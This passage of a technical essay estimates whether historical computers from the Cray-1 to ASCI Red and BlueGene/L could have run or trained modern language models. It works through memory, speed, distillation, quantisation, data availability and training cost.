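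By 1998, a PC with 128 MB of memory could hold about 200 million parameters at 4 bits each and still have room for the operating system. At the 31 million operations a second that EXO Labs' program achieved, each token would take 13 seconds. If better code reached a third of the processor's peak speed, each token would take between three and four seconds. Both speeds are slow for a conversation but bearable for a question left overnight, since even the slower one would produce over 2,000 tokens in eight hours.

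These figures are relevant to Yudkowsky's guess about "a desktop computer from 1996" only if a mind can fit into a few tens of millions of parameters, or into a quite different kind of program that needs no more memory than that. A much larger model would have to be read from disk for each token, and the disk would limit its speed. A PC of that time could read perhaps 5 MB a second, so a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take nearly 12 minutes per token, assuming the PC had enough disk space to store it.

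### Supercomputers of the 1990s

Intel built ASCI Red for the US Department of Energy. Mattson and Henry report in *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* that it had over 4,500 nodes, each a small computer, and 594 GB of memory in total. A model with 27 billion parameters would take up 108 GB at 32 bits per weight, less than a fifth of that memory, so it would fit without compression.

Each token takes 54 billion operations. ASCI Red reached about 1.3 trillion FLOP/s in 1997 on Linpack, the standard benchmark for supercomputers. At that speed, a token would take about 0.04 seconds.

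Linpack results, however, overstate how fast the machine would run a language model. Linpack solves one enormous set of equations and can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, whereas a language model working on a single text uses each weight once per token. If each node's memory delivers a nominal 530 MB a second, the whole machine can read 2.4 trillion bytes a second, and reading 108 GB takes 0.045 seconds. In practice, memory often delivers half its nominal rate or less, so 0.1 seconds is more realistic.

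The nodes also have to exchange results, because each needs the combined output of thousands of others before it can begin the next layer. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 120 exchanges per token. Sending a message took about 20 millionths of a second on machines of this kind, and combining results from 4,500 nodes takes about a dozen rounds of messages. Including the time to transmit the data, one exchange might take a thousandth of a second. The 120 exchanges would then add 0.12 seconds per token, three times as long as the arithmetic takes at Linpack speed.

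With these delays combined, ASCI Red would generate an estimated four tokens a second rather than 24. Even at two tokens a second, a 100-word answer would take a little over a minute. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of a hundred or more for the machine to be useless for running such a model.

Its memory could also hold much larger models, with over 500 billion parameters at one byte per weight. If such a model used all its parameters for every token, the arithmetic alone would take about 0.8 seconds per token at Linpack speed. A model of that size that used only 27 billion parameters per token would need no more arithmetic than the smaller model. So the largest computer of 1997 was fast enough to run models of the size people use for serious work in the 2020s, at roughly the speed of a person typing.

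## How much ability fits in a small model

A Cray-1 could hold a model with about 14 million parameters, a good 1998 PC about 200 million, and ASCI Red more than 500 billion. Whether any of these machines could have run an intelligent program depends on how much ability fits in a model of that size. That amount has grown quickly because developers have found several ways to make small models more capable.

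### Distillation

One way to fit more ability in a small model is distillation, which means training the small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). If the task is to name what a photograph shows, ordinary training gives the student only the photograph and the correct answer. Distillation also gives it the probability that the teacher assigns to every other answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that when a photograph shows a BMW, a good teacher gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The student can learn from this that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

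For each training example, the developers do the following:

1. They run the teacher, whose last layer produces a score zᵢ for each possible answer i.
2. They turn the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.
3. They run the student on the same example at the same temperature, which gives its probabilities qᵢ.
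4. They calculate the loss, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.
5. They adjust the student's parameters to reduce the loss.

Ordinary training uses the same loss, but with p = 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so it pushes the probabilities of both "garbage truck" and "carrot" towards zero.

The temperature matters because good teachers assign nearly all the probability to one answer. If the teacher's scores are 10 for the BMW, 4 for the truck and 0 for the carrot, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. The difference between truck and carrot then has almost no effect on the loss. At T = 5 the probabilities are 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student can learn from all three. A language model teacher offers even more to learn from, because at each position it supplies a probability for every token in its vocabulary,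 typically tens of thousands, instead of the single correct token that a text supplies.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A network with about half as many parameters made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors was trained without the other aids used for the large one, such as slightly shifted copies of the training images.

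The researchers also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It learned about threes only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits, some of which look a bit like a 3.

In a speech recognition test, researchers distilled ten networks of 85 million parameters each into a single network of the same size. The single network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging all ten, with a tenth of the computation.

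The idea of distillation predates the term. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of neural networks in which one acquires the other's knowledge by learning to imitate it. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that a single small model can acquire the knowledge of a large group of models.

### What the teacher costs

Producing a distilled model includes training and running its teacher, which can take far more compute than training the student. A student with 14 million parameters, the right size for a Cray-1, needs about 8 × 10^19 operations to learn from a trillion tokens. If its teacher has 100 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, training the teacher took 6 × 10^24 operations, and running it on the student's trillion tokens takes another 2 × 10^23. The total is about 74,000 times the compute needed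 to train the student alone.

A company that already has the teacher model can ignore most of this compute or spread it over many students. The 1977 laboratory couldn't, because without the tape it would first have to train the teacher on a computer far too small to hold it.

The compute used to train a teacher isn't strictly part of the minimum needed to produce a capable small model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that training the small model directly is better when developers want only one student and don't yet have a teacher. Distillation is better when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student.

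Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, has a guess about why large models help so much in producing small ones. A model may need room during training to keep track of a huge number of possible patterns, nearly all of them false. Once it has found the true ones, developers can fit those into a much smaller model. If he's right, a machine can have enough memory to run a model but far too little to train it.

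### Fewer bits and more data

Quantisation reduces the memory each weight takes. In a common version, the program divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, along with one scale for the group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.35, the scale is 0.05. A weight of 0.31 becomes 6, which the program reads back as 0.30, and a weight of −0.12 becomes −2, or −0.10. Each weight takes 4 bits, and its share of a 16-bit scale adds half a bit, so a model with 16-bit weights shrinks to 28% of its original size.

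The rounding errors partly cancel out because each result is a sum over many weights. Most models lose little ability at 4 bits per weight but usually lose a lot at 2 bits, unless the developers trained them with coarse weights from the start, as with BitNet.

Developers can also train a small model on far more data than is optimal for their training compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The same compute would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. The larger model would probably have been better, but running it would take almost ten times as much memory and computation.

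More training data helps a model of fixed size less and less. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a model's prediction error as aN^−α + bD^−β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that depend on the method. Extra data reduces only the second term, so however long the training, the first term remains unless the model has more parameters or a better method is used.

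### How fast models have shrunk

In their 2023 paper TinyStories, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research showed that models with under 10 million parameters can write fluent stories several paragraphs long. Models with over ten times as many parameters, trained on ordinary text, often couldn't. The small models could do this because their stories use only words that a child of three or four knows. They also depended on larger models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their training stories.

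General-purpose models also need fewer parameters than they once did. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% in 2020. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, released in 2025, scores about 53% with 0.6 billion parameters.

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast this happens. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it actually has. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, did at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from four months earlier. Across 29 models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according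 to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the highest density grows about elevenfold a year.

The data don't support extrapolating that rate to models small enough for a 1998 PC, although it implies that the ability of a 7-billion-parameter model from February 2023 would fit into about 40 million parameters by April 2025. The reference models had between 5 million and 800 million parameters, and most of them did no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so the researchers used larger published models to relate prediction error to scores. The trend therefore describes models with billions of parameters and may not hold for anything that fits on a Cray-1. The team also helps develop the MiniCPM models, which do well by this measure.

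Xiao and colleagues found that common ways of compressing a finished model, including distillation, usually produce a model with lower density than the original. They attribute the rising density to better designs, training algorithms and data.

The table shows some downloadable models of late 2026. Their scores are from an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the index as a combination of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

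| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Memory at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 3.1 billion | 13 GB | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion | about 4 billion | 18 GB | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 7.5 GB | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 15 GB | 6 |

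Muse Glimmer has twice as many parameters as MiniCPM5 and a much lower score, so size is a poor guide to ability even among models of the same year. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) ranks MiniCPM5 by the number of parameters it uses for each token. That is the right number for judging speed, but the computer has to store all 15 billion parameters, which take up about 60 times the memory of a good 1998 PC and over 900 times that of a Cray-1.

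Inkling 2 Mini runs half of its layers three times for each token (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). This adds computation without adding parameters, which would suit a Cray-1 user, who would have more time than memory.

A score of 20 represents real but patchy ability. According to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), Qwen3.8 27B gets 48% on a test of office automation, 15% on a very hard general exam and 4% on a set of hard physics problems. ASCI Red could run a model of this size at an estimated four tokens a second. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task, mostly reasoning, so each task would take the machine over seven hours.

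Much smaller models can at least hold a conversation. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a post from January 2026, recommends the 4-bit version of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which runs on almost any PC from the past decade with 4 GB of memory. The author thinks it seems at least as smart as a ten-year-old in most conversations. This is one user's impression, and conversation is among the easier tasks for a language model.

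### Falling prices

People often cite falling prices as evidence that models are shrinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, which found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

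But a price can fall for reasons unrelated to a model's size. Chips improve, a server reads the weights once for many users, a model uses fewer of its parameters for each token, or it needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. None of these lets a model fit into less memory. Competition also affects prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability, which may be why its price falls fastest at first.

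Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are almost the same size and have the same score, yet a task costs $0.59 with one and $3.53 with the other. By the densing law's figures, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 266-fold between the end of 2022 and August 2024. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of that ability shrank only about 50-fold in that time, so other causes must account for the remaining factor of five.

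Estimates of the price trend vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes earlier estimates of the annual fall in price, which range from threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared thousands of models and found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman and Bye get a much faster decline partly because they follow the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu follows prices across the market.

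### Facts take up space

Some of what a model learns is hard to compress. A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store every sum, but it can't work out the year a particular football club began from the other things it has learned. If the year could be any of the past 500, the model needs about 9 bits to store it, because 2^9 is 512.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 facts, from famous to very obscure. Among 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Any difference between newer and older models of the same size was too small to distinguish from chance. If facts had compressed as fast as the densing law predicts, scores would have risen about ten times as fast as they did. Newer models of a given size did get better at reasoning and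 following instructions, so Li concludes that small models are catching up in skills but not in knowledge.

Li cites two measurements of how much information fits in a model. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation more generally and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

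At those rates, the 14 million parameters that fit on a Cray-1 hold between 28 million and 50 million bits. If storing a fact and connecting it to the right question takes 50 bits, the model can hold between 560,000 and a million facts, with no room left for grammar or reasoning. Ten facts about each word in a 30,000-word vocabulary would use up about half of the smaller number.

### What a person knows, and the 286

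Byrnes used GPT-3 to estimate how much a person knows. He guessed that the model would compress to about 100 GB, and that it stored about 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip and similar knowledge as any person. A person would then hold about 1 GB of such knowledge. About a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex should hold about 10 GB. As a check, he noted that a person would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him too high if anything.

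In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone would take up about 3 GB.

A commenter objected that the estimate assumes a 2022 language model already holds everything a person needs for language, which is the hardest part of the question. Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, argued that a very compact store of knowledge takes more computation to use, so a machine can't save on both memory and computation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seemed to do more thinking per operation than the brain, even though its knowledge was more compact. The estimates for both GPT-3 and the brain are rough guesses.

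Byrnes objected to Yudkowsky's 286 on the grounds that 16 MB is too little for what a mind has to know. He called this a hunch, which seems about right. People store at most 10 GB, which is 625 times as much, but a person could forget a great deal of that and still be intelligent. Going by the figure for Peek's books, 16 MB would hold about 48 books. That many well-chosen textbooks would cover a good part of what a scientist needs, though not how to see, move or get on with people.

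The objection about live video is weaker, because the program can skip most of the pixels. At 14 microseconds per pixel, finding the ball takes 0.07 seconds, and following it in a window of 40 by 40 pixels takes 0.023 seconds per picture. Reading in the picture adds less than a hundredth of a second, so the program can follow the ball at about 30 pictures a second, which is fast enough to catch it. But this would use all of the processor's time, and recognising a face or a room full of objects takes much more computation than finding a ball.

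### Looking facts up

A 286's 16 MB limit restricts how much a program can hold in memory at once, but the program can read more from disk. The same is true of larger machines. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote llama2.c, has proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that lacks most encyclopaedic knowledge but can reason and look up whatever else it needs.

Old computers were fairly well suited to retrieval. Looking up a fact means reading a few kilobytes from disk rather than a whole model, and a Cray-1 disk could do that in less than a tenth of a second. Each disk held about 300 MB, so eight would hold 2.4 GB, a quarter of Byrnes's original estimate for a person. Retrieval also helps most with obscure facts, where small models are weakest. Li cites research in which models got such facts wrong from memory but did well when they could look them up.

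The core can't look everything up, though. It has to identify which fact it needs, locate it roughly, and interpret the text it retrieves. Somebody who knows no chemistry gets little out of a chemistry handbook. Byrnes thinks people's advantage over AI is their ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar, and that this ability doesn't depend much on stored knowledge, in which case the core could be small.

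Karpathy had in mind a core with a few billion parameters. Even a core with one billion takes up 500 MB at 4 bits per parameter. That is four times the memory of a good 1998 PC, but less than a thousandth of ASCI Red's. The one-billion-parameter core would have to be about 70 times smaller to fit on a Cray-1. Li's measurements don't rule out a core that small, because they set a minimum size for storing facts, not for reasoning.

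## What it would have taken to train a model on old machines

Even if a model small enough for a Cray-1 can reason well, somebody has to train it first. Training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, so the training time is 6ND divided by the speed of the machine. Choosing that speed is the hard part, because few programs come near a processor's peak.

EXO Labs' Pentium II generated 39.31 tokens a second with the 260,000-parameter story model. Training that model on a billion tokens would take as much computation as generating three billion, or 2.4 years at that speed. But the program was doing only about 20 million operations a second, 6% of the processor's peak. At a third of the peak, training would take about five months.

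Big computers usually lose less speed when training a model than when running one. All the training text is available in advance, so the program can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens. Linpack speeds are therefore a better guide to training than to running. ASCI Red reached 1.338 trillion operations a second on Linpack, according to TOP500's *ASCI Red*. BlueGene/L reached 280.6 trillion, according to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005).

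The table uses those speeds and, for the Cray-1, the Los Alamos routines' speed of 140 million operations a second. It leaves out memory limits, and a real training program might well take two or three times as long.

| Model and training text | Operations | Cray-1 (1976) | ASCI Red (1997) | BlueGene/L (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 parameters, 1 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^15 | 4 months | 19 minutes | 6 seconds |
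| 15 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 9 × 10^16 | 20 years | 19 hours | 5 minutes |
| 124 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1,700 years | 64 days | 7 hours |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | about 10^21 | over 200,000 years | 24 years | 41 days |
| 27 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 | 550 million years | 57,500 years | 270 years |

OpenAI didn't publish the compute used to train GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019, so the blogger dynomight collected four estimates, ranging from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 operations, and settled on 10^21. The lowest is based on one pass through the training text, but OpenAI made several. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At a nominal 123 trillion operations per second each, those chips could have done at most 2.4 × 10^21 operations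 in that time, so 10^21 is about right if they ran at 40% of their peak.

The 41-day estimate for BlueGene/L also comes from dynomight. It already allows for some inefficiency because it uses the machine's Linpack speed rather than its theoretical peak of 367 trillion operations per second. At half the Linpack speed, training would take about 12 weeks. So the largest computer of 2005 was fast enough to train GPT-2, 14 years before OpenAI released it.

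Smaller models were possible earlier. A Hacker News commenter who appears to be dbrll claimed that a Cray X-MP from 1984 could have trained a model with 7 to 10 million parameters in about six months. The claim checks out, since training 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10^16 operations, or 174 days at the commenter's assumed speed of 800 million operations a second. The commenter also thought a Cray T3E from the mid-1990s could have trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. ASCI Red would have needed 64 days to train that model on one pass through 10 billion tokens. Most T3Es were several times slower, so the claim is plausible only for a large T3E or with less text.

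At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. In a year, a Cray-1 could therefore have trained about 6 million parameters on 120 million tokens, ASCI Red about 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, and BlueGene/L about 8.6 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens. The Cray-1 estimate is especially rough because DeepMind's ratio comes from much larger models.

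The Cray-1 would in any case run out of memory first. If each parameter takes 8 bytes during training, as in dbrll's program, 8 MB holds at most a million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 million tokens would take only ten days. ASCI Red has enough memory for the model it could train in a year, but that model is about 45 times smaller than the 27-billion-parameter model it could run.

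### The cost in money

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* turns the question into one about prices. The research group assumes that a leading model of today takes 10^26 operations to train, about 40 times as many as the last row of the table. It then estimates the cost of that many operations in present-day dollars:

- $9 billion trillion (9 × 10^21) on ENIAC, the computer built for the US Army in 1946
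- $12 billion on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012
- $105 million on rented Nvidia H100 chips in 2026

These totals follow from the group's assumptions. ENIAC did about 500 operations a second, so in nine years of nonstop work it would complete 1.4 × 10^11 operations. Building and powering one for that long cost about $12 million in today's money, and the job needs 700 trillion ENIACs. The group later mistakenly describes the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, when by its own figures it is 719 billion-fold.

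However, MIT FutureTech assumes that ENIAC runs at full speed all the time, while Titan runs at 25% of its peak and the H100s at 40%. It says that two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, judged the 25% historically reasonable. ENIAC's electronic memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers, so the machine couldn't have stored a model at any price. Its cost figure therefore shows only how much cheaper arithmetic has become.

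The Titan figure is more interesting because somebody might have paid it. It may be too high, since the group uses Titan's speed for 64-bit numbers. Titan's graphics chips could do about three times as many operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for training, and that could bring the cost down to around $4 billion.

But the $12 billion figure also assumes that the price of the hardware is spread over seven years. It covers 67 Titans used only to train the model for their entire service lives. A company that wanted the model in three months would need almost 1,900 Titans. Building them would cost over $180 billion in the dollars of the time, and the company would have to find other uses for them afterwards.

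Researchers at Epoch AI asked how large a training run people could have carried out in 2012 with the GTX 580, the graphics chip used to train AlexNet that year. Multiplying one chip's speed by the number of chips would give too high an answer, because chips that share a job have to wait for each other's results. The researchers therefore used a simulator that models the communication between chips.

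In the simulation, 16 million chips complete 10^26 operations in three months while staying above 80% of the best speed they can sustain. The chips hold 1,024 copies of the model, each learning from different text. Each copy's layers are divided into 32 stages, and 512 chips share the calculations within each stage. At $300 each, the chips would have cost around $5 billion.

Some of the inputs, such as the delays in the network, are guesses. The $5 billion also leaves out the servers, the network, the buildings and the electricity. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so 16 million would need about 4 gigawatts, the output of roughly four large nuclear reactors. Still, both estimates put a 10^26 run in 2012 within the means of a rich government that badly wanted one. AlexNet's training used two chips for less than a week. The simulated run uses eight million times as many chips for about 15 times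 as long, which makes it over 100 million times as large.

GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would have been far cheaper than that. dynomight gives the machine's price as $290 million. If it served for five years, 41 days of its time come to $6.5 million before electricity. OpenAI's run in 2019 cost about $43,000 at rental prices, by Karpathy's reckoning, so waiting 14 years made the same training about 150 times cheaper. (Newer training methods have since reduced the cost much further.)

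### What people have trained on old hardware

The calculations so far are for training runs that nobody carried out. The best real example is still ATTN/11, the small transformer that learned to reverse a row of eight digits on a PDP-11/34A. It followed Xortran, a project in which dbrll used an IBM 1130 from 1965 and a PDP-11/20 from 1970 to train a model on XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

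The PDP-11/34A has no floating-point hardware, so ATTN/11 uses fixed-point arithmetic, storing each number as a whole number on a fixed scale. On a scale of 256, the program stores 0.5 as 128 and 1.75 as 448. Multiplying these gives 57,344. Both numbers were scaled by 256, so the program divides the product by 256 once, which it can do quickly by shifting the bits eight places. The result is 224, which represents 0.875, the correct answer.

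A scale of 256 is fine enough for making predictions but too coarse for learning. Its smallest step is about 0.004, so if a weight should change by 0.00025, the change rounds to zero and the weight never moves, however often the program repeats the adjustment. dbrll therefore keeps a second, 32-bit copy of each weight on a scale of 65,536, where the same change counts as 16 steps. The program calculates the adjustments on a scale of 32,768. Multiplying an adjustment by a number on the 256 scale and shifting the result eight places leaves it on the 32,768 scale, so the extra precision takes no extra time.

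ATTN/11 needs 19.2 KB of the machine's 32 KB of memory. Copies of the parameters take up half of the 19.2 KB, the code about 5 KB, and intermediate results about 3 KB. Most language models learn with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter automatically. dbrll avoided Adam because it stores two more values per parameter and needs a square root and a division for every update. Instead, dbrll set three step sizes by hand, which served much the same purpose but is only possible with a model this small.

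Each training step uses one row of eight digits. The model got 22% of the digits right in the first 50 steps, where guessing would get 10%, and had reached only 27% by step 150. Accuracy then rose quickly, to 66% by step 250 and 100% by step 350. By then the model had seen only 350 of the 100 million possible rows, so it must have learned the rule rather than memorised the answers.

Others have since got similar results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*, Dave Plummer ran the same program on a PDP-11/44 in about three and a half minutes. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained a transformer with the same number of parameters on a 1989 Macintosh, using HyperTalk, the scripting language of Apple's HyperCard. That model learned to put eight digits into a different fixed order.

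These projects show that computers of the 1970s had everything the basic mechanism of a transformer requires. In the Hacker News discussion, the commenter who appears to be dbrll wrote that "the hardware was never the bottleneck, the ideas were". But a model of 1,216 parameters is weak evidence for that claim. Training it on 2,800 digits took about 20 million operations by the 6ND rule. Training GPT-2 took 50 trillion times as many, which would have taken the PDP-11 some 500 million years at the same speed.

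Reversing digits is also an unusually convenient task for a transformer. The model only has to learn which position to copy from, whatever the digits are. One layer is enough, and dbrll could leave out the feed-forward part of the usual design, where language models seem to store many of their facts. The program can also generate as many training examples as needed, each with a known answer, whereas a language model needs text that people have written.

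### Finding enough text

In 2025, two Hacker News commenters argued about whether anybody in 1997 could have trained a story model with about 300,000 parameters. rahen thought a Cray or a good workstation could have done it. The other commenter wrongly reasoned from Llama 3 that training takes at least 750 times as much memory as running, so that even this tiny model would need about 100 GB. Meta trained Llama 3 on many chips, each with its own memory, to finish sooner. The memory needed for training depends mainly on the number of parameters and on how much text the program processes at once. Even at a generous 16 bytes per parameter, 300,000 parameters take up less than 5 MB, which is less than a home PC had in 1997.

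rahen was therefore right about the computer, as the five months on a Pentium II also suggest. But rahen's opponent had a better argument, which came from the history of handwriting recognition. LeCun (1998) and his colleagues trained LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, in two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. They recalled that in 1989 a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training "and more data than were available", so nobody considered it. LeNet-5 had only about 60,000 parameters. If researchers lacked the data for that, it seems a stretch to say, as rahen did, that the data for a language model were simply available.

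GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset used to train the story model, so in 1997 people would have had to write the stories. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would take 600 writers a year if each wrote 5,000 words a day for 250 working days.

Training a general model like GPT-2 requires a large amount of ordinary text. OpenAI used 40 GB from some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, puts a typical English token at three to four bytes, so 40 GB is 10 to 13 billion tokens, or at least 7.5 billion words. One of dynomight's readers wondered whether anyone could have collected that much text in 2005, the year Reddit began.

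The total amount of machine-readable text at any date is hard to estimate, but well-known collections give a rough idea. The Brown Corpus, the standard collection of American English in the 1970s, had one million words. GPT-2's training text is more than 7,000 times as long. In 1988, IBM researchers began work on a translation system using the digitised debates of the Canadian parliament. MIT FutureTech describes this collection as just large enough for a model that counts short sequences of words. The British National Corpus, finished in 1994, had 100 million words, about a 75th of what GPT-2 used.

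By 1998, the web had grown enough that Google, still a project at Stanford, had collected 24 million pages, about 148 GB including formatting codes. Without the codes and junk, that might have been roughly as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-2. In 2006, Google published statistics on a trillion words of web text, more than 100 times GPT-2's amount. Someone in 2005 could therefore almost certainly have gathered enough text to train GPT-2, although they would have needed another way to pick out the good pages.

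MIT FutureTech argues that this text was a product of better hardware, since people wrote it only once they had cheap computers and the internet. Scanning printed books would also have depended on better hardware, in the group's view, because accurate scanning software is a form of AI and improves with more training compute. The group's argument seems right for web text. Its estimates leave out the cost of producing the text.

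Storage was less of an obstacle. The Cray-1A at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) had sixteen 300 MB disks, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Together they could hold about an eighth of GPT-2's training text. The centre also had a tape archive called the TeraBit Memory. If it held a terabit (125 GB), as its name suggests, the rest of the text would have fitted there. ASCI Red had two one-terabyte disk systems, according to *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, which together could hold about fifty copies of the text.

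A determined laboratory could also have paid people to type training text. A typist working at 60 words a minute for six hours a day produces 5.4 million words in a working year. The million-parameter model that fits on a Cray-1 would need about 15 million words, or three typists for a year. Typing GPT-2's training text in a year would take 1,400 typists. At $10,000 each, a reasonable annual wage for 1977, they would have cost $14 million, not much more than a Cray-1. The shortage of text was much easier to overcome than the shortage of computation, since a Cray-1 would have needed over 200,000 years to train on the GPT-2 text.

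By the time a computer could train something close to GPT-2, enough text was already in digital form that typists would not have been needed to enter it. The 600-million-parameter model that ASCI Red could have trained in a year would have needed 36 to 48 GB of text, about as much as Google's founders had in 1998. The 8.6-billion-parameter model that BlueGene/L could have trained would have needed 500 to 700 GB, which the web of 2005 could easily have supplied.

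The 15 trillion tokens in the last row of the table would take up 45 to 60 TB, far more than ASCI Red's disks could hold. Typing them would take two million people one year. At 100,000 words per book, the typists would need about 110 million different books to copy from, out of the roughly 130 million that Google estimated existed in 2010.

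## Whether better learning methods would have made training affordable

The estimate that a Cray-1 would need over 200,000 years to train GPT-2 depends on the methods OpenAI used in 2019, which may have used more compute than necessary. A stronger defense of the old claims is that if a laboratory in 1977 or 1997 had known much better methods than today's, its computers might have been fast enough to train an AI as well as run it.

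Learning methods would have to be far more efficient to make training practical on older computers. ASCI Red would take 57,500 years to train a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, so finishing in a year would require a method that uses 57,500 times less computation. A Cray-1 would need a 550-million-fold reduction, even if it had enough memory. Evidence on whether such reductions are possible comes from researchers' progress so far and from the human brain, which learns by a method that nobody has managed to copy.

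### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues published a neural network that read handwritten digits from American zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small pictures. The program went through the set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation.

Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the network to see how much 33 years of research would have helped its makers. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original training. The original pictures are lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then updated the training one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

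| Change | Passes through the pictures | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Switching off random parts of the network during training, with simpler neurons | 80 | 32 |

These changes cut the errors by about 60%, and the finished network runs as fast as before. But the two changes that needed no extra passes accounted for only 10 of the 50 errors removed. Removing the other 40 required much longer training, which by Karpathy's estimate would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. Extra passes did little for the original method, so the new ideas were necessary, but most of their benefit depended on extra computation.

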